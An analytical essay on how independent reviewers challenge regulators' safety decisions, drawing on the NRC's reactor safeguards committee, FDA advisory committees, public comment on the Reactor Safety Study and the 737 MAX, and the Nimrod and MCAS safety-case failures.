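The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 part-time members, who serve four-year terms and may work no more than 130 days a year. They report to the NRC's commissioners, not to the staff whose work they review. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, describe the staff's review as often siloed and focused on compliance, while the committee looks at the plant as a whole. (Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC.)

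The staff first write a draft safety evaluation of the application. A few committee members may already have spent many hours with the applicant and the staff on the reactor's hardest features. The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, then discusses the evaluation and publishes a report. If the committee recommends changes, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they see no need to. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

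Over four recent fiscal years, 55% of the committee's meetings were fully open to the public. Another 38% were partly closed, which let members discuss a company's trade secrets, and 7% were fully closed.

Outsiders who can't get into a licensing hearing can sometimes get the committee's attention. When Westinghouse sought approval for its AP1000 reactor, an academic at Duke University raised several concerns. The committee examined one of them and concluded that the values Westinghouse had used were cautious enough. The academic did not need to live near a plant or draft an admissible contention. But the committee was free to ignore the concerns, whereas a licensing board has to rule on any contention it admits.

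### The Fermi letter

In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, had set up its own safeguards committee and did not have to publish the committee's advice. The committee told the AEC that there was not enough information to assure that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that the company could resolve the problem on its planned schedule and wanted the AEC to do more experiments. This objection was an undercutting defeater, because it challenged the evidence for safety without claiming to know that the reactor was dangerous.

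The AEC withheld the report, but one commissioner, Thomas Murray, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, about it. The AEC offered to show the Joint Committee the report in confidence, but the committee refused. The AEC also refused to give the report to Michigan's governor. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a construction permit on the condition that the company resolve the doubts before operating the plant. Labour unions contested the permit but failed to stop construction.

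Congress then considered whether to make such reports public. The AEC feared that publication would make the committee less candid. The Joint Committee's staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because others could read them, and pointed out that a published report would give people at a hearing a basis for cross-examination. Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, worried that public controversy might discourage people from serving.

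A 1957 law required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made its reports public, except where they contained classified information. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but it could no longer withhold it from the governor of the state where the reactor would be built.

The committee's later *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) concerned an application to run the finished reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its intended power. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, though little radioactivity escaped. The committee's complaint ten years earlier had been about missing evidence, not this fault, so the accident does not prove that the committee was right.

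### What its reports changed

In 1959 the committee refused to call a proposed reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe enough without a stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1966 it reported that the industry and its regulator had paid too little attention to emergency planning. The NRC eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans.

A more recent case is NuScale's small reactor, which the committee discussed at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020. In its 2020 report, the committee concluded that the reactor could operate without undue risk to the public, but it left several issues open, including boron dilution. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, which restrains the chain reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, so the water that condenses from the steam contains hardly any. If enough of that water flows back into the core, the chain reaction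 could restart after shutdown. When NuScale applied in 2022 for approval of a more powerful version, it had changed the design to deal with the issues the committee had raised.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since the NRC's staff may have been pressing some of the same points. The committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its fiscal year 2023 recommendations in full, and the rest in part. That could mean the committee is persuasive, or that it mostly asks for things the staff are willing to do.

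The committee also often recommends no action. It reviewed six early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, and recommended action on only one. For the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi, it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions in river traffic, and the staff then asked the applicant for more analysis. One useful objection in six reviews might be reasonable if the other five sites were sound, but we can't tell whether they were from the count alone.

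### A narrower remit

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows. The order also says the committee's licensing reviews must focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC soon exempted the licence renewals for the Perry and Clinton plants from its own rule requiring committee review. Bowen and colleagues call the exemptions poor regulatory practice, although they agree that most renewals no longer need the committee's review. The committee had reviewed all 89 renewals that the NRC approved by July 2025.

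On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the change permanent. The Vanguard USA reports that it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee would no longer review licence renewals automatically or assess the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. It would no longer review emergency planning outside the plant, which in 1966 it pressed the industry to take seriously. The rule sets a minimum of seven members, compared with nine over the past year and twelve in 2023.

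The NRC described the rule as "modernizing" the committee's role, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency's list of planned rules, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, gave the rule a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

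The rule saves little money, less than $400,000 a year by the NRC's estimate. It may not save much time either. Bowen and colleagues calculate that the committee's reviews took up about 3% to 11% of the time needed to license new reactors. Their figures exclude the hours that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings, and that preparation may have cost as much as the committee itself.

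There is a good argument for letting the committee skip reactors identical to ones it has already reviewed, but people disagree about who should decide that a reactor raises no new issues. Bowen and colleagues want the committee to decide, because the commissioners have less technical breadth and would rely on advice from staff who might prefer not to have their work reviewed again. They also worry about political pressure, since Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without cause in 2025. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's reactor business, made much the same argument in 1962, when he told Congress that the committee may not be an effective check on the staff if the staff choose what it sees.

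The House of Representatives passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in November 2026 (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Diana Harshbarger, a supporter, said the bill would direct the advisory committee to novel, safety-significant issues of reactor design that the committee had not already acted on (EIN Presswire, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*). The bill still needs the Senate's approval.

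Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner who supports the reform, recalled in EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform* that the committee had been valuable when the commissioners were struggling with a technical issue and wanted a second opinion. But commissioners ask for a second opinion only on questions that already trouble them, so a committee that waits to be asked is less likely to find a problem they have overlooked. This is a reason to let such committees choose some of their own subjects, as the European Union's scientific panel on AI can when it issues alerts.

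### How a drug committee meets

The FDA can usually choose whether to consult a committee about a drug. Most committee members are doctors, scientists and statisticians from outside the agency, and others represent patients or consumers. An industry representative may take part but does not vote.

Before a meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing paper on the evidence, and the FDA publishes both. At the meeting, the company presents its case first. The FDA's reviewers then present theirs, which may include doubts about how the company ran a trial or analysed the results, and the committee members question both sides. An open public hearing follows, in which anyone who has registered can speak for a few minutes. Many speakers are patients who want the drug, and the chair asks speakers to disclose any financial ties to the company.

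The members then discuss questions that the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They vote simultaneously, so nobody can first see how a respected colleague votes, and then explain their votes one by one. The explanations can be more useful than the total. Two members may vote no, one because the trial was too small and the other because the drug damages the liver, and the company would need to respond differently to each.

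### How often does the FDA follow the vote?

The FDA acted against its committees' advice 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, according to a 2019 analysis by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the agency was more cautious than the committee. An earlier study of new drugs found disagreement in 28% of decisions from 1997 to 2006. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings and reports that the FDA's later actions matched 85% of recommendations.

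Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had favoured. It also approved about a third of those they had voted against, usually without asking the advisers again.

This looks like the opposite of Zhang's result, in which the FDA mostly erred on the side of caution. The difference may be partly due to how long researchers follow each drug. Suppose a committee favours a drug, the FDA rejects it because of a problem at the factory, and the company fixes the problem and wins approval two years later. Researchers who count the first decision will record a disagreement, while those who count the eventual outcome will record an agreement. After a negative vote, following the drug for longer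 can instead turn an agreement into a disagreement, because the company may return with better evidence and win approval. The FDA may then have had good reason to depart from the vote, but without a second meeting the public never learns whether the new evidence would have satisfied the committee.

These agreement rates don't measure the committees' influence. A committee that always voted yes would agree 85% of the time with an agency that approved 85% of applications, even if the agency ignored its advice. The committees in the study of 88 meetings were more selective than that, voting 24 times against putting a product on the market or keeping it there. But when a committee and the FDA's reviewers have read the same trial results, they will often reach the same conclusion independently.

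The FDA also consults its committees less often than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the subject, interprets their findings as a sign that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. The counts can't establish that motive, since the mix of applications may have changed and the pandemic disrupted the last two years. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. He considered them a lot of work for both the agency and the companies. He left the FDA that November.

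### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was a hard test of non-binding advice. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug early because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other, with an identical design, found no benefit.

The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing paper for the committee instead of the usual separate ones. The agency's clinical reviewers were enthusiastic, but one of its statisticians disagreed in the same document. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

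The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. The committee had not voted on whether clearing plaque was good enough. Three of its members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the Daval study.

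The FDA's view of plaque has some support, because a related drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial reported in 2022. But the FDA had shifted its case for approval to a claim that its advisers never had the chance to challenge. Reviewers who have rejected one argument for approval would reasonably want to examine the evidence for a new one.

The published vote could not stop the approval, but it still had consequences. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress could read that nobody on the committee had accepted the main evidence, which made the approval much harder to use as proof that the drug worked. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of such drugs and limited payment for aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024.

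### Ties to industry

The people who know most about Alzheimer's trials have often run them for drug companies. These ties might give some committee members a reason to please the applicant, but a committee that excluded everyone with such ties would lose some of its best critics. The FDA can grant a conflict-of-interest waiver when it needs a particular member's expertise.

The ties seem to affect votes somewhat. Peter Lurie and colleagues found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how members voted at meetings from 2001 to 2004, but removing the conflicted members would not have changed the result of any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that, in votes from 1997 to 2011, members with financial interests only in the applicant voted for it 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. The figure was 76% for members who had sat on an advisory board for the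 applicant alone. Members who also had ties to the applicant's competitors showed no such bias.

Money may not have changed anyone's mind in these cases, because companies may hire experts who already favor their drugs. This hardly matters when choosing a committee, since a member who was always going to vote yes is of little use as a challenger. Pham-Kanter's result suggests excluding people who work only for the applicant and being more lenient with those who work for several rival firms. That would be harder in a field with only a few companies.

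The reactor committee's rules sound stricter. New members may have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, a summary of a 2026 vacancy notice. But even after selling all their stock, someone who spent thirty years designing water-cooled reactors may still hold the same assumptions as other engineers who design them.

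An agency can also bias a committee through its choice of members. About half the voters in the study of 88 FDA meetings were temporary members. Their recommendations matched the FDA's later action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but the difference could be due to chance.

### When does a committee challenge?

A committee that supports a proposal may still challenge it. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards backed a sweeping revision of the reactor regulations "at a high level" but disputed particular steps in the staff's reasoning. A draft guide stated that any reactor complying with the existing regulations would inherently have adequate defence in depth, meaning enough separate layers of protection that no single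 failure leads to disaster. The committee agreed this was true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the AEC had written the regulations. It saw no evident reason why the same should be true of reactors with new coolants and little operating history, and it asked the staff to specify when the claim holds.

The committee found another gap in the method for calculating a reactor's worst-case release of radiation. The staff's guidance covered a loss of cooling but left unclear whether applicants also had to consider a sudden surge in the chain reaction with no emergency shutdown. The committee warned that such a surge could do much more harm in some very small reactors. These objections are as specific as a good contention, and neighbours didn't have to hire an expert to raise them.

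Other comments in the letter have little to do with challenge. The committee worried about how the public would react to large radiation figures calculated under unrealistic conditions. It also suggested that the NRC might extend simpler quality-assurance rules, intended for repeat copies of a reactor, to the first reactor of its kind. An opponent would be unlikely to have proposed that, but a committee whose job is to give its honest opinion should be free to recommend looser rules as well as tighter ones.

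The committee had prepared the letter partly through six months of closed sessions with the staff. Outsiders could read the letter's conclusions, but they had not heard the staff defend the proposal or learned which objections the committee had dropped. The committee urged the staff to use the public comment period to look for gaps and contradictions before the rule became final.

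## Can public comment find technical errors?

The reactor committee wanted NRC staff to use the public comment period to find gaps in their proposal. Far more people can comment than join a hearing or a committee, and outsiders have found serious errors this way. Getting an agency to correct those errors is harder, especially when the evidence that would settle the matter is secret.

### What an agency owes its commenters

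The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual American procedure for making binding rules, called notice and comment. An agency must normally publish the proposed rule, or at least describe the issues, and name the law that allows it to act. It must then let anyone send in facts and arguments. The final rule must include a concise statement of its basis and purpose. A commenter doesn't need standing, a lawyer or an admissible contention.

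Judges have interpreted the Act as requiring agencies to publish their evidence and reply to critics, though it doesn't explicitly say so. They did this most famously in a 1973 case about dust from new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a brief summary of its test results but had not disclosed where or how it ran the tests, according to Quimbee's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*. The manufacturers got the details only after the rule was final, and their experts then found fault with the tests. Judge Leventhal held that an agency should not base a rule on crucial data that only it has seen. His court sent the rule back so that the EPA could answer the criticisms.

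Leventhal also required commenters to show why an alleged mistake could have affected the result. Courts now generally require agencies to answer "significant" comments, meaning those that raise a relevant point that, if correct, would call for a change in the rule. In the footbridge test, the builder could reasonably ignore a comment that said only that the sandbags were too light, but would have to reply if the commenter added that the bags were 8% too light and the bridge passed by only 5%.

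In 1977 a federal appeals court in New York applied both duties to a food safety rule. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, the FDA had required some smoked fish to be heated to 180°F for at least 30 minutes to prevent botulism, but had not disclosed the data behind this standard. A company that smoked whitefish objected that such heat destroyed its product. The FDA had not properly answered, and the court refused to enforce the rule against whitefish. The ruling did not show that cooler smoking was safe. A duty to answer comments also helps companies that want weaker safety rules, and they can often afford better experts than their opponents.

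Courts can suspend a rule, cancel it or demand a better explanation, but they rarely settle the science. The EPA kept its dust limit after the cement case, and the same court upheld it in 1975. Some judges doubt that the Act requires agencies to disclose their data. Brett Kavanaugh made that argument in 2008, before he joined the Supreme Court. The duty to reply to comments has stronger legal support. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution rule largely because the agency had not adequately answered a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out of the scheme.

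### Who comments, and what changes

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined eleven rules from three agencies. Businesses and their associations wrote most of the comments on environmental and traffic safety rules, and ordinary citizens hardly took part. But Golden found little sign that businesses dominated the results. Agencies mostly made modest changes and were more willing to make them when commenters agreed with one another.

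Jason and Susan Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. It found that final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not move in the same way for other groups. The study measured whether commenters wanted more or less regulation, not whether their comments were correct. Businesses may have had more influence partly because they sent better technical information.

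Agencies also make many decisions before the comment period. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found that, before the EPA published its proposals, industry had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did. By the time an outsider sees a proposal, staff may have spent years on it and be reluctant to reconsider its basis.

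Large numbers of comments do not seem to overcome this. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla et al., 2022) found that the EPA was less responsive to mass campaigns, in which an organisation gets thousands of supporters to send near-identical letters, than to other comments. This is reasonable for technical claims, because ten thousand copies of an objection contain no more evidence than one. The NRC received only 33 submissions on its 2026 hearing proposal and still dropped several parts of it.

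None of these studies measured how many technical errors commenters found or missed. Following individual objections is a more useful way to learn this.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how his team used fault trees, which break a large failure into combinations of smaller ones, and combined the probabilities of many chains of failures. The team published a draft in 1974 and a final report in October 1975. Because the study was not a rule, commenters could not ask a court to make the team reply.

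Even so, a group from the American Physical Society, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, concluded that the draft had badly underestimated later cancer deaths, partly because it left out long-term exposure to contaminated ground. The final report estimated these deaths more fully. The agency's regulatory staff had also thought the draft optimistic about some consequences, but in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400)* the agency's director of regulation, Muntzing, still substantially agreed that the risk was very low.

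The authors handled other comments poorly. Several reviewers asked them to label certain death figures "early fatalities", because the figures excluded people who would die of cancer years later. The authors did not do so. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 of them remained in the final version. (This was the critic's own count, so it probably includes points on which the authors reasonably disagreed.)

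Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary for the public, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Lewis. The group took testimony for a year. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low.

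They also checked some of the authors' replies. Commenters had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater, which would then carry radioactive strontium into a river. The authors answered that even in a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, the strontium would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. But the study itself gave a release of more than 100 curies a day. That river carries about 32 billion litres a day, so the concentration would be

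$$\frac{100 \text{ curies}}{3.2 \times 10^{10} \text{ litres}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9} \text{ curies per litre}$$

The limit at the time was 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the strontium would have exceeded it by a factor of about ten. Anyone with the report could have caught this error if they could find the figures. But the report was nearly a foot thick, with no index or continuous page numbers. Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" and found it very hard to trace a calculation from one appendix to the next.

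The study had taken three years and millions of dollars, while reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version. Much of the country's expertise was inside the reactor industry, whose employees may have felt less free to criticise. But lack of expertise was not the whole problem. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, noted that Lewis's group had found little that its own reviews had not already covered in 1975. It took three more years and a congressman to get an official answer. (In a separate comparison, EPRI argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk, which Lewis's group did not accept as established.)

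In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's public summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of accident risk reliable (NRC, 1979). It did not reject the whole study, and fault trees later became a standard tool of reactor regulation.

Lewis and colleagues were surprised that so few commenters had discussed human error, although the study's results depended heavily on it. Two months after the NRC's statement, operators' mistakes worsened the accident at Three Mile Island. Commenters choose their own subjects, so even many expert comments can leave an important part of an argument almost unexamined.

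### Returning the 737 MAX to service

In the second case, the agency did reply to its commenters at length. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. In both crashes, one faulty sensor had caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In August 2020 the FAA proposed repairs, including new software that compares readings from two sensors, and received about 230 submissions.

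The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) sets out what they raised and how the agency answered. These were some of the main technical objections:

| Objection | FAA's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, so the aircraft needs a third | MCAS switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and the aircraft can fly safely without it | None |
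| Some pilots may lack the strength to turn the manual trim wheel, which adjusts the tail | The new software limits how far out of position the tail can get, and tests found the forces acceptable | None |
| Pilots should be able to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker | The breakers are hard to reach, and a pilot might pull the wrong one | None |
| Emergency checklists contain mistakes and too many steps to memorise | Some wording was wrong, but combining steps could make pilots forget one | Corrections to two checklists |
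| A note on flying with faulty equipment conflicts with existing policy | The note is unnecessary | Note removed |

The FAA called the changes minor. One changed "or" to "and" in a checklist for when the captain's and first officer's altitude readings are both unreliable. Pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had tested the checklists in the meantime, and the FAA credited both their evaluation and the comments, so commenters may not have caused every correction. But the removal of the note can be traced to an airline trade association.

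Other authorities took seriously two ideas that the FAA had turned down, which suggests that the other objections had some merit. The ALPA (2020) statement, from a pilots' union that had raised concerns about the trim wheel and the false stall warning, called the engineering fixes sound. But when Europe's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, it let pilots stop a false stall warning. In December 2022 Congress required airlines eventually to fit the MAX with a way to silence such warnings and with an additional source of angle data. These decisions don't prove that the FAA's version was unsafe.

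The dispute over a third sensor was partly about what MCAS had to do after a sensor failed. Commenters wanted it to keep working, while the FAA thought it was enough for it to shut down harmlessly. The FAA's position depended on the claim that pilots could control the aircraft without MCAS, and commenters could not see the detailed tests and analyses behind that claim.

### False and machine-written comments

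In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. According to *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by New York's attorney general, nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for the repeal, funded by the broadband industry, produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

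The comments that caused the FCC the most legal trouble were few and specific. A California county and its fire service had warned that repealing net neutrality rules could slow emergency communications. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the FCC to reconsider public safety, because it had not properly addressed such warnings.

The student's software could only recombine stock text, but language models can make every comment different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all comments submitted, and people asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that opponents of proposed limits on gas heaters in southern California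 had used an AI-powered campaign platform to help generate more than 20,000 comments, and that some of the supposed senders said they had not submitted any. The regional air quality board rejected the limits, though that doesn't show that the comments changed its decision.

A comment submitted under a false name can still contain a correct calculation. If a machine-written comment had pointed out the strontium error, the error should have been corrected. The greater danger for technical review is that staff will not find such a comment. Reading 20,000 differently worded comments at five minutes each would take one official about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Agencies can use software to group similar comments, but Lewis and colleagues, writing about comments grouped by hand, warned that grouping can lose the specific point of an objection. Requiring commenters to identify the disputed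 page and assumption would help staff sort the comments, although a language model can invent a plausible page reference.

### When the decisive evidence is secret

Several commenters on the 737 MAX asked for the underlying evidence, including the safety analysis of MCAS and its fault trees. The FAA refused because Boeing had marked the material as proprietary, and federal law forbids officials from disclosing trade secrets. It added that manufacturers might tell regulators as little as possible if they expected it to be published. The agency said the public had enough information, citing as proof its summary of nearly 100 pages and the roughly thirty comments on the sensors, many of them detailed.

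Those thirty comments are weak evidence that public comment can find technical errors. Engineers could write them because the general behaviour of such sensors is public knowledge, so the comments don't show what the same engineers would have found in the fault trees.

Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for a limited set of documents so that independent experts could evaluate the Boeing 737 MAX, according to AJOT's *FlyersRights aviation experts cast doubt on safety of Boeing 737 MAX ungrounding*. A federal appeals court let the FAA withhold them in an opinion by Judge Tatel (2023). The case was about freedom of information, so the court did not decide whether the public had seen enough to comment properly. The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) describes a similar ruling that let the road safety regulator withhold Tesla's technical information. The companies owned the evidence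 in both cases, whereas the agency in the cement case had its own tests to disclose.

A public version of a safety argument can leave out design secrets and still be useful if readers can challenge its reasoning. It would have to state exactly what the developer claims is safe, for which uses, and which assumptions connect the evidence to that claim. For each important test, it would give the method, conditions, number of trials and results, including failures. The reactor study shows why readers also need the numbers behind each calculation and a way to find them. The footbridge's builder could publish how far the deck swayed under a marching crowd without revealing the design of its dampers.

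The developer should also list what it has withheld and explain which claims depend on it. If the claim that pilots can manage without MCAS rests on a secret flight test, for example, readers would know that they can't check that evidence themselves. An independent person who has seen the test could report whether the public summary describes it fairly and whether any reviewer disagreed. The FAA used a similar check, a board of government experts from outside the original certification programme, and published the board's report. But it declined a commenter's request for its employees' objections to the proposal, so the public could not learn whether people who had seen the secret evidence shared the commenters' doubts.

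## Why have independent reviews missed fatal flaws?

Commenters on the 737 MAX could not see the evidence they most needed, but reviewers with full access have missed fatal flaws too. The independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft supported the case without reading the reports behind it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding how far Boeing had changed MCAS, the flight control program involved in both crashes. Before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost, engineers with doubts about safety had to prove the danger.

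### Nimrod and hazard H73

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave writes that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

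BAE's engineers had in fact listed the risk of a fire at the hot duct, as Hazard H73. But they had not properly assessed it, and they left it both "Open" and "Unclassified". Overall they left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. (These groups overlap, so the two figures do not add up to 70%.)

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ had sent someone who was poorly briefed, and it later endorsed the work although its staff had read none of BAE's reports. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, QinetiQ's task manager either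 signed off reports without reading them or approved others doing so.

The ministry's team then had to deal with the open hazards. It had left the project to an inexperienced official with little supervision, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE later accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised.

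BAE's conduct made QinetiQ's job harder, but the challenge failed at an early step that required no special expertise or courage. A reader of the reports could have noticed that H73 had no rating and asked why.

Haddon-Cave traces much of the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what this meant for the safety case. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base might have made the connection, but they had no part in writing the case and very few of them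 knew it existed.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that it would handle like earlier 737s despite its larger, repositioned engines, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail surface has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on a single movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The first version also needed a signal from a sensor measuring the force of the turn, but the new version could act on the reading of one angle sensor.

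Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office in Seattle oversaw them. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from nine other aviation authorities and NASA, and some of its own staff who had not worked on the MAX, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

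The reviewers found that the certification documents had not kept up with the changes to MCAS. Information about the system was scattered, and Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function in any document it submitted. The FAA probably had too few overseers, and some had limited experience of key features of the aircraft. The overseers had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were good enough. A separate FAA board, which decided what training pilots needed, was not fully aware of MCAS either, because a description of it was no longer in the draft crew manual.

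There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The reviewers wanted these engineers to be able to talk to their FAA counterparts without fear of punishment. At least one Boeing engineer had seen the central problem. In a 2015 email, which Congress made public in 2019, the engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor.

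Boeing accepted that risk because it expected pilots to recognise the fault and correct it. Among other things, it assumed, based on FAA guidance, that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately adjust the trim to relieve them. The crews in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The FAA's overseers were unlikely to challenge an assumption that came from their own agency's guidance. On 7 November 2018, after the first crash and four months before the second, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots which procedure to use, so it still relied on them to rescue the aircraft.

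It took longer to establish how far Boeing had misled the FAA. The chair of the international review, Christopher Hart, only asked in his covering letter whether inadequate communication was partly to blame. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported more bluntly that Boeing had withheld key information. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. (A jury acquitted the only one of them whom prosecutors charged.)

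But deception explains only part of the failure. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed its process for approving changes to an existing design. That process handled individual changes well, but not their combined effects or how pilots would cope. The reviewers warned that a complex aircraft can meet every regulation and still be unsafe.

### Proving that Challenger would fail

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joint became less flexible in the cold. The evening before the launch, with a forecast below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. This was the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight.

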